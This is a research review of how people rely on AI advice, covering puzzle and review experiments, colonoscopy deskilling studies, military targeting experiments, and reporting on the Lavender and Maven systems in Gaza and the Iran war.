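The time limit had a more consistent effect. People took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, and their accuracy fell. Those who saw an explanation followed less of the right advice and rejected less of the wrong advice. Haduong and Smith suggest that people in a hurry relied more on the AI, and one participant described doing so. But people who relied more on the AI would also have followed more of the right advice, so it looks more like they got worse at telling right advice from wrong. This evidence is only suggestive, because in the statistical models the kind of pressure predicted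 overall accuracy but neither of the two reliance measures.

### Puzzles with planted wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the effects of a time limit and a reward using seven puzzles that people can usually solve if they stop to think. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, built on the language model GPT-4o, as much as they liked or not at all. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

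The first experiment had 359 participants and no time limit or reward. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when it was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give the wrong one. They opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

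The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds. Shaw and Nave did not ask people for an answer before they used the chatbot, and many would have given the tempting wrong answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence of harm, because who had the chatbot and when it was wrong were both randomly assigned.

In the second experiment, with 485 participants, about half had 30 seconds per puzzle and the others had no limit. In the third, with 450 participants, about half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others received no bonus or feedback. Everyone in both experiments also solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

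| | No time limit | 30-second limit | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 80% | 67% | 88% | 92% |
| Followed wrong advice | 75% | 72% | 80% | 58% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 47% | 33% | 42% | 64% |

Under the time limit, participants followed right advice less often and wrong advice about as often. This suggests they were worse at telling right advice from wrong, but the difference between the two changes was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Shaw and Nave also scored a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, so the lower rate for right advice may be partly due to people who would have accepted it with a few more seconds. Both follow rates cover only the puzzles for which participants opened the chat, which they did for 54% of puzzles without the limit and 50% with it. The limit did not increase use of the chat, perhaps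 because typing a question and reading the reply takes up much of the 30 seconds.

When Shaw and Nave pooled their three experiments, a deadline lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both for people who had correct AI advice and for people who had no AI. Under the deadline, people with correct advice still scored much higher than people without AI. Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate AI buffers the effects of time pressure, although correct advice did not make the drop in accuracy any smaller.

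The pooled data also suggest how a deadline makes it harder for people to correct an AI. Among people who consulted the chatbot and received wrong advice, the time limit cut the share who rejected the advice and found the right answer by about 12 percentage points, to 6%. The share who rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 14%. Some of them may have suspected the advice was wrong but lacked the time to work out the right answer.

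With the bonus and feedback, by contrast, people rejected 42% of wrong advice, up from 20%, and followed slightly more of the right advice. They had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more sceptical of the chatbot.

People with the bonus and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong advice. They solved 64% of puzzles without the chatbot but only 46% when it was available and wrong. For people without the bonus and feedback, the figure fell from 42% to 31%. The motivated group had more right answers to lose and lost at least as many to wrong advice, although each figure for solving without the chatbot is based on one puzzle per person.

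Shaw and Nave changed the bonus and the feedback together, so their experiment cannot show which of them helped. The bonus gave people a reason to work through the puzzle, while the feedback showed those who had copied a confident but wrong answer that the chatbot makes mistakes. An employer who wanted to copy the result would need to know which one to provide, because immediate feedback is not always possible. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, though a bonus for accuracy could still be paid then. Adding one group with only the bonus and another with only the feedback would separate the two effects.

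Other research suggests that money sometimes matters. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), financial stakes made people with AI advice more accurate and less likely to ask for it. But the penalty for misjudging hotel reviews brought almost no improvement, and those participants received no feedback after the practice questions. Only 12 of the 97 studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed discussed how payments might have affected the results. Among the few that varied payments, one found an effect on overreliance and another found that the amount at stake did not change people's trust in a model. The tasks and measures differed too much to tell why the results disagree.

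### From a 30-second puzzle to an emergency

The evidence that time limits make people follow more AI advice overall comes mainly from the studies of pathologists and alien puzzles. Neither study reported the effects on right and wrong advice separately, so part of the effect could be that people got worse at telling the two apart. In the hotel review and reasoning puzzle studies, people seemed worse at this under a deadline, though without clear statistical support, and there was no sign that they followed more advice overall. The only clear change in this ability was an improvement when people received both a bonus and feedback.

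The timing of the advice may explain why deadlines had different effects. The pathologists saw the AI's estimate as soon as they saw the image, and the largest rise in the alien experiments came when the recommendation appeared with the puzzle. In both cases, accepting the advice was the quickest way to finish. People judging hotel reviews already had their own answer, and people solving the reasoning puzzles had to open a chat and ask, so using advice took them extra time. No experiment here tested this explanation directly across tasks, but it fits Cao and colleagues' finding that people follow less advice when they have less time to reconsider.

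Participants in these experiments had one task and a known deadline of 10 or 30 seconds. Many emergencies allow more time, but people often have to judge how much longer they can spend checking while the patient gets worse or the aircraft comes closer, and they may have several other tasks to do at the same time. The captain of the *Vincennes* decided to fire about four minutes after he learned of a possible threat, but he was in the middle of a gun battle and did not know exactly how long he could wait. Rosbach and colleagues point out that in routine work, pathologists usually feel rushed because many cases are waiting, not because each image has a countdown. Hours of that pressure could tire people in ways that ten images would not.

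A 20-cent bonus resembles an emergency less than a 30-second limit does. It may make someone work through a puzzle, but it is unlikely to frighten anyone, and fear could change how people use advice. The bonus is also the same for every right answer, whereas failing to treat a heart attack is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, so a doctor might sensibly act on an alarm that she thinks is probably false. Researchers can describe higher stakes, as in military scenarios with many casualties, but participants know that nobody will die if they choose badly. Interviewed for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw called the puzzle experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" and said that he and Nave planned field studies in medicine, law and education.

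## How experience with a system changes reliance

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who were told after each puzzle whether they had been right could see that the chatbot made mistakes. People who use a system at work also learn from its record, which is mostly successes. A radiologist whose software has been right 200 times in a row has some reason to check it less closely, because every check takes time and none has found an error. But she is then less likely to notice if the software is wrong on the 201st image.

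Checking less can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose the software makes an error on 5 of every 100 images, and the radiologist discovers an error only if she examines the image carefully herself. She finds all five if she examines every image, but only about one if she examines one image in five. The software then seems to be wrong only 1% of the time, which gives her a reason to check even less.

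### Constant reliability and missed failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

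After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine switched between high and low reliability. For some people in the constant group, reliability was consistently low, so high accuracy alone does not explain the result. One possible reason is that each switch to low reliability produced a run of failures, which prompted people to start checking again.

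When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the routine's failures very efficiently, regardless of its reliability. But this may not apply to harder judgments. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of the research, also found automation bias among people doing a single task, usually a diagnosis that was difficult to verify. An operator can check a gauge at a glance, but a doctor may have to work through the whole case to check a diagnosis. The review also found that few studies had reported a statistical test of automation bias against a control condition.

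Researchers sometimes deliberately give a system a good record early in an experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Professional experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions, but the experiment can't show how much the first ten suggestions affected reliance on the later ones, because every radiologist saw them.

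*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, perhaps because people practicing with a reliable system mostly see it succeed again. A long record of success can also mislead people about unusual cases. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may meet a kind of case that its training data did not cover and give a wrong answer with full confidence. A busy clinician who relies on the system's past performance may not question that answer.

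### A simulated nuclear crisis

An experiment for an undergraduate thesis tested how people respond when a system with a perfect record gives alarming advice. The 113 participants read five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each described by 25 early-warning indicators. For each crisis, they estimated the probability that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, then decided whether to strike first. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis, or about four seconds per indicator.

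Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. The student running the experiment had actually written the assessments to suit the test. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In these four crises, one group saw the AI make no mistakes, while the other saw it fail once, when it gave an unreasonably high risk for a clearly low-risk crisis.

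In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the probability of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Experience in the first four crises | Share who launched in the fifth | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI with no failures | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI with one failure | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The numbers of people are inferred from the percentages and the total of 113. People who had seen the AI only succeed launched more than three times as often as people who had seen it fail or people without AI, and both differences were statistically significant. They also estimated a higher risk of attack than people without AI, so the advice had changed their beliefs as well as their decisions. The risk estimates of people who had seen the AI fail did not differ significantly from those of people without AI.

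The groups were small. If four of the eleven people who launched after a faultless record had decided otherwise, that group's rate would have been 20%. The rates in the other two groups were nearly identical, but with so few people the true rates could differ by more than ten percentage points in either direction. The main result also depends on a single test crisis, and 68% of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise.

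The experiment also had no group that received the same assessments from a human adviser. People might have followed a human expert with a faultless record just as often, and the result would then be about advice in general rather than automation. Sánchez cites some evidence for this from medicine, an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

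The student gave reasons why automation bias could be weaker or stronger in a real crisis. Leaders might put much more effort into checking advice when the stakes are real. They may also be more sceptical of AI than the participants, and more reluctant than the general public to use nuclear weapons. But they would face more stress and more complicated information. A real system might draw on thousands of indicators that nobody could review in time, and its operators might have seen it succeed for years instead of in four short exercises. Nobody has tested these possibilities on the leaders who would make the decision.

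Answering a survey is also unlike taking part in a crisis. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues for experimental wargames, in which people make a series of decisions against opponents and researchers change one feature at a time, such as whether the players have AI advice. Rautenbach expects players to behave more like real decision-makers than survey participants do. Such games could also let an AI build a longer record before it fails.

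### How much one failure should change trust

In the simulation, one failure seems to have led people to judge the indicators for themselves again. But in the forecasting research by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it had done better than the human forecaster. Losing trust in a system can therefore correct overreliance or lead people to reject a system that does better than a person.

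Someone who starts with no idea how accurate a system is can estimate its accuracy as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). After four straight successes, the estimate is 5/6, or 83%, but if one of the four cases is a failure, it is 4/6, or 67%. A large loss of trust is reasonable here because the record is short. After 200 straight successes, the estimate is 99.5%, and one failure among the 200 lowers it only to 99.0%. A person who abandons the system over that one error has overcorrected, unless the error reveals a weakness that the other 199 cases did not test.

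What a person learns from a failure therefore matters as much as how much trust she loses. If the radiologist finds that the software missed a fracture because the patient's wrist was in a plaster cast, she can trust it less only on images with casts. If she learns only that the software can be wrong, she may start rejecting its advice on every kind of image.

The AI's failure in the nuclear simulation was unusually easy to learn from. The AI had already exaggerated the danger in a low-risk crisis, and it made the same kind of mistake in the test. Participants could also read the indicators on which the AI had based its assessment. The test included no correct warning that was hard to confirm from the indicators, so it can't show whether participants had become better at recognising bad advice or would have rejected a correct warning too. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use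 planned failures in training.

Figures from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) help to show how overcorrecting after an AI failure affects accuracy. The paper combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The AI contradicted the person's first answer with right advice in 21% of all cases and with wrong advice in 13%. People accepted only 34% of this right advice but rejected 80% of the wrong advice. If seeing a failure made them 10 percentage points less likely to accept either kind, they would lose about 2.1 right answers per 100 cases and avoid about 1.3 wrong ones, so they would do slightly worse overall. The operators of a nuclear warning system might still accept that loss, because a strike launched on a false warning could start a war.

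### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

People can catch a system's mistakes only if they can do at least part of the task themselves. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose their manual skill when a machine does the work. Colonoscopy offers a way to test whether this happens with AI, because doctors already measure how well they perform. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

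Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen. It was switched on or off automatically by date, so the same endoscopists used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when the endoscopists were still getting used to the software.

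The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination.

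Because the study was observational, something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that the heavier workload could have given endoscopists less time or made them more tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

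The results with AI support some of this doubt. In the second period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. The rate with AI was no better than the 28.4% they had achieved before the software arrived, although randomised trials had led doctors to expect a clear increase. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered both later rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI had weakened the endoscopists' unaided performance, which made the software look more useful by comparison. If they are right, trials whose endoscopists alternate between working with and without AI may exaggerate its benefits.

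Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may have changed their habits without losing any ability. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists who can count on AI may pay less attention to scanning each image and more to viewing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about the growths they find. The study's authors, replying to this letter and to other critics, said that the study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for more rigorous trials.

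### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because this measure did not require laboratory results.

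Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, that share rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced ones, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Neither group's share after removal differed significantly from its share before AI.

This evidence against a loss of skill is weaker than it first appears. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. They also gained nothing from the AI while using it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced endoscopists were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

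Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured performance after removing the AI altogether, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. They suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once people stop using AI. But the Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found no decline even while endoscopists were working both with and without AI. It covered 4,712 examinations over three years at a hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Endoscopists with high detection rates before AI continued to improve in examinations without it, and those with low rates showed no significant change.

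The endoscopists in the Japanese study could have improved for reasons other than the AI over its three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial wrongly suggests that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when everyone in that study was highly experienced.

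Doctors who train with AI from the start may fail to develop a skill, rather than lose one they already had. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI performed better later, but it studied only six endoscopists, too few to separate the effect of training from differences in ability. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials and found that AI helped these doctors detect more adenomas while they were using it. The paper identifies the effect on their later performance without AI as the priority for future research.

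Researchers rarely follow people who use AI advice for this long. The typical experiment lasts one session, and the nuclear simulation gave people a record of only four cases. Sánchez searched for studies of doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI and found only the Polish one. The search missed the Norwegian and Japanese studies, which also concern colonoscopy. All three studies measured how many growths endoscopists found, but none reported how often endoscopists accepted the software's right and wrong marks. The studies therefore can't show whether months of use made endoscopists more likely to follow the software when it was wrong.

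## How soldiers respond to AI advice on targets

Unlike the colonoscopy studies, experiments on military targeting record which advice people accept, but the strikes are imaginary. Press reports from Gaza and Iran describe real strikes but give almost no figures on how often officers rejected a system's proposal. The experiments suggest that people with military training are fairly cautious about AI advice, while some reports describe officers approving targets within seconds.

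### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or to an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice images with feedback, they classified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden.

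After most answers, participants received a second opinion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They read either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained for the task or that this testing and training was still under way. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overestimate it, and people who know a lot to understand its limits. The results broadly fit this pattern. People with the least background in AI were slightly more likely to be averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more background, then levelled off among those with the most.

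The study's index of "background" mostly measured exposure to AI. Familiarity and experience, such as having read about AI or used a translation app, made up 80% of the index, and the other 20% came from two quiz questions that only 25 of the 9,000 people answered correctly. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who understand how AI systems fail. The researchers also could not randomly assign people's level of background, so other differences between these groups, such as age or education, may explain part of the curve.

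Horowitz and Kahn studied members of the general public and argued that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. A later experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, tested that assumption.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets from a compulsory international relations course and compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the five easier images, where participants could still check the advice against the visible features.

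Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of easy trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues also report rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, which count only trials with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. These rates are about twice as high mainly because they leave out the trials with correct advice, about half of the total, in which nobody could have made this mistake.

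Even the second pair of figures doesn't quite match the follow rate defined earlier, because it appears to include trials in which the person had already given the AI's wrong answer and so could not switch to it. On the practice images, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If their first answers in the easy trials were about as accurate, cadets followed wrong advice in roughly 10% of the trials where it differed from their first answer, and the public in roughly 35%. These estimates are rough because the practice images had no time limit and nothing hidden.

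The practice scores also suggest a simpler explanation for the difference than military training in the use of AI. Cadets could usually identify the aircraft themselves, so they had less need of help. The public barely did better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept a second opinion, especially from an adviser described as extensively tested, and participants did not know that half of the advice was wrong.

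The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But a score based on five images is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment removes only part of any difference in skill. Background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, although a straight-line estimate could miss a curved relationship like the one Horowitz and Kahn found.

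The two surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying aircraft does not require knowledge of technology, but they accept that the cadets had seen more of AI by 2025. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. An experiment that trained only some cadets in AI would test the effect of training much more directly.

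### The reported aversion to right advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of trials, far more often than automation bias. They define algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice and say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their numbers do not fit that description.

The public sample should have produced about 1,560 easy trials with AI advice, since 702 people each saw five easy images and four of the nine conditions involved an AI. Kahn and colleagues report 1,592. Disagreements alone would have given only about 780 trials, because the advice was right or wrong at random and so would have contradicted the first answer about half the time, however skilled the participants were. The cadets' total of 516 is also close to the expected number of all their easy trials with AI advice, about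 524.

Kahn and colleagues' count of aversion almost certainly includes many trials in which people were already right, agreed with the AI and kept their answer. The AI's advice would have been right in about 796 of the public's 1,592 trials, and the count includes 718 of these. For all 718 to be real rejections, people would have had to get at least 90% of those aircraft wrong at first, when guessing gets half of them right. For the cadets, the figure would be about 89%, although they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly.

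Cadets in the experiment changed their answers less often overall than the public did. They may have been better at spotting wrong advice, or they may have followed less advice of every kind. Telling which would require knowing in how many trials the person was wrong and the AI was right, and how often the person switched in those trials. The experiment also does not establish that people rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice, or that cadets were as averse to AI as the public.

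Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, so what Kahn and colleagues call automation bias may be a response to advice in general. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials compared with 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to consider stated testing in real life, but in this study it was unrelated to accuracy, so it could not help cadets identify wrong advice.

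An earlier experiment produced much more overreliance. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), participants identified people in images as enemies or civilians and decided whether to kill them in a simulation. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were civilians and had to decide under great uncertainty, whereas the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft's visible features with a guide. People may reject advice more often when they can check it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this explains the results.

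### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, is the largest of these studies of military personnel. The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky worked with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross to rebuild the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and test 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments.

In the project described in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assessed intelligence on possible targets that came from either an AI system or human analysts. If automation bias were the main tendency, they should have approved more strikes when the intelligence came from the AI.

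*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

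Personnel may have judged a recommendation by its source when they had little else to go on. An officer who sees only a recommendation to strike a building has to decide how far to trust whoever produced it, but if she can also see the underlying intelligence, she can judge that instead. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the paper's abstract, which describes the added information as "explainable AI" and reports that it led to more thoughtful evaluation. A reader commented on that post that the second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each strike.

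However, raising approval of AI intelligence to match that of human intelligence is an improvement only if the two are about equally reliable. If human analysts are more reliable, preferring their intelligence is good judgment rather than algorithm aversion. The comparison also doesn't separate correct intelligence from incorrect intelligence, so it cannot show whether the extra detail helped personnel reject bad targets.

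The same commenter lists characteristics associated with approving more strikes, including wanting revenge on the adversary, being male and holding conservative political views. If that summary is right, responses to targeting advice vary partly because of people's attitudes to the war itself, which a better interface would not change.

Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations. He also objects that legal scholars often assume, without citing experimental evidence, that officers will defer to AI. The study gives a reason to doubt that assumption, at least for people considering individual strikes in a survey.

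### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from journalism. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible bombing targets. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had been directly involved in AI targeting. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

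According to these officers, the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring anyone to examine the raw intelligence. One described the people checking targets as a "rubber stamp" and said they usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The army knew that the system made what it regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been marked in error. A check of the target's sex would catch very few of them, because it cannot distinguish a militant from a man with a loose connection to one, or none. Officers who relied on this check would follow nearly all the right advice and nearly all the wrong advice. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour per name.

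Later accounts have made the 20-second figure sound more general than it was. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by another commenter on Schneier's post, refers to reports that many operators approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. In Abraham's article, the figure is one officer's serious testimony about their own practice, not an average.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement quoted by Today in the Markets, it described the "system" as a database that human analysts used to verify targets they had already identified, and said its procedures require an individual assessment of each target. In September 2026, after the film *NAZA* made similar accusations, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions, and that limits on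 expected civilian deaths are never meant to produce automatic approval.

Kahn and colleagues partly agree with the military. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required before a strike. On that account, commanders make the important decision before any officer reviews a case, because accepting a lower level of confidence adds thousands of names to the list, including more wrong ones.

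RUSI, a British defence research institute, notes that Israeli military lawyers must sign off on every target, whether a person or an AI proposed it, even when there are hundreds in a day. Abraham's sources also describe people approving each target. The dispute is about how closely those people checked the targets. Records of how long each review took and how many targets reviewers rejected would do much to resolve it.

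Critics see the approvals themselves as part of the problem. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Evidence about individual officers' judgment could not settle this claim about the purpose of the approvals, because an officer might assess every case honestly under rules that allow very high civilian losses. According to soldiers' testimonies collected by the Israeli group Breaking the Silence and cited in the NZ Herald, the army accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member. A former legal adviser to the military put the accepted ratio in 2014 at one civilian for a high-level militant.

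### Maven in the war against Iran

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff identify targets and plan strikes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. In the 2026 war against Iran, the military combined Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to identify and prioritise targets, according to a Georgia Tech article (2026) based on reporting by the *Washington Post*.

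American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that the US military used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

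A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that interval doesn't measure how long people spent reviewing each target, because many people work at once and staff may have prepared some targets long before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that humans will always make the final decision to shoot, while AI can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. He was describing data processing, which could leave people more time to think if commanders used the time saved for checking rather than for more strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries were using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

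On the first day, 28 February, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The building had once belonged to the military base next door. Defense One (2026), citing the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, reports that a fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. The article argues that the strike indicates Maven moved targets through the process faster than people could validate each step.

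Other accounts suggest that more time might not have been enough. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless someone had compared old and new satellite images, which showed new walls and a separate entrance. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

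The experiments measure a different kind of mistake. The West Point cadets saw the aircraft for themselves before they received advice, so their errors were largely independent of the AI's. A reviewer who checks a proposed target against the same outdated record that produced it will usually agree with the proposal, however careful or sceptical she is. Her chance of catching the error depends on having independent evidence, such as a recent image, and enough time to look at it.

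The cause of the strike is still disputed because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, also cites Bloomberg's reporting that investigators listed overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision. These accounts could all be true, since a person can approve a recommendation that a system based on faulty data.

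US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and added AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A second system could catch errors like this one if it uses different sources, such as public maps. If it uses the same database, it will repeat the error, and the matching result may make the reviewer more confident.

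### Caution in experiments, speed in war

*Black Box Warfare* describes an experiment in which personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from an AI than when it came from people. This is consistent with the reports of rapid approval, because personnel can be averse to AI advice and still approve most of it. This would be true, for example, if they approved 90% of the human-sourced strikes and 75% of the AI-sourced ones.

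An AI system that proposes far more targets can lead to far more strikes, even if soldiers are less willing to approve its proposals. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If soldiers approved 90% of the first group and 75% of the second, the human-led process would lead to 90 strikes a year and the AI system to almost 13,700. He considers this a deeper risk than automation bias. Armies have often refrained from striking lawful targets, partly because they could not find or attack them all, and AI partly removes that limit.

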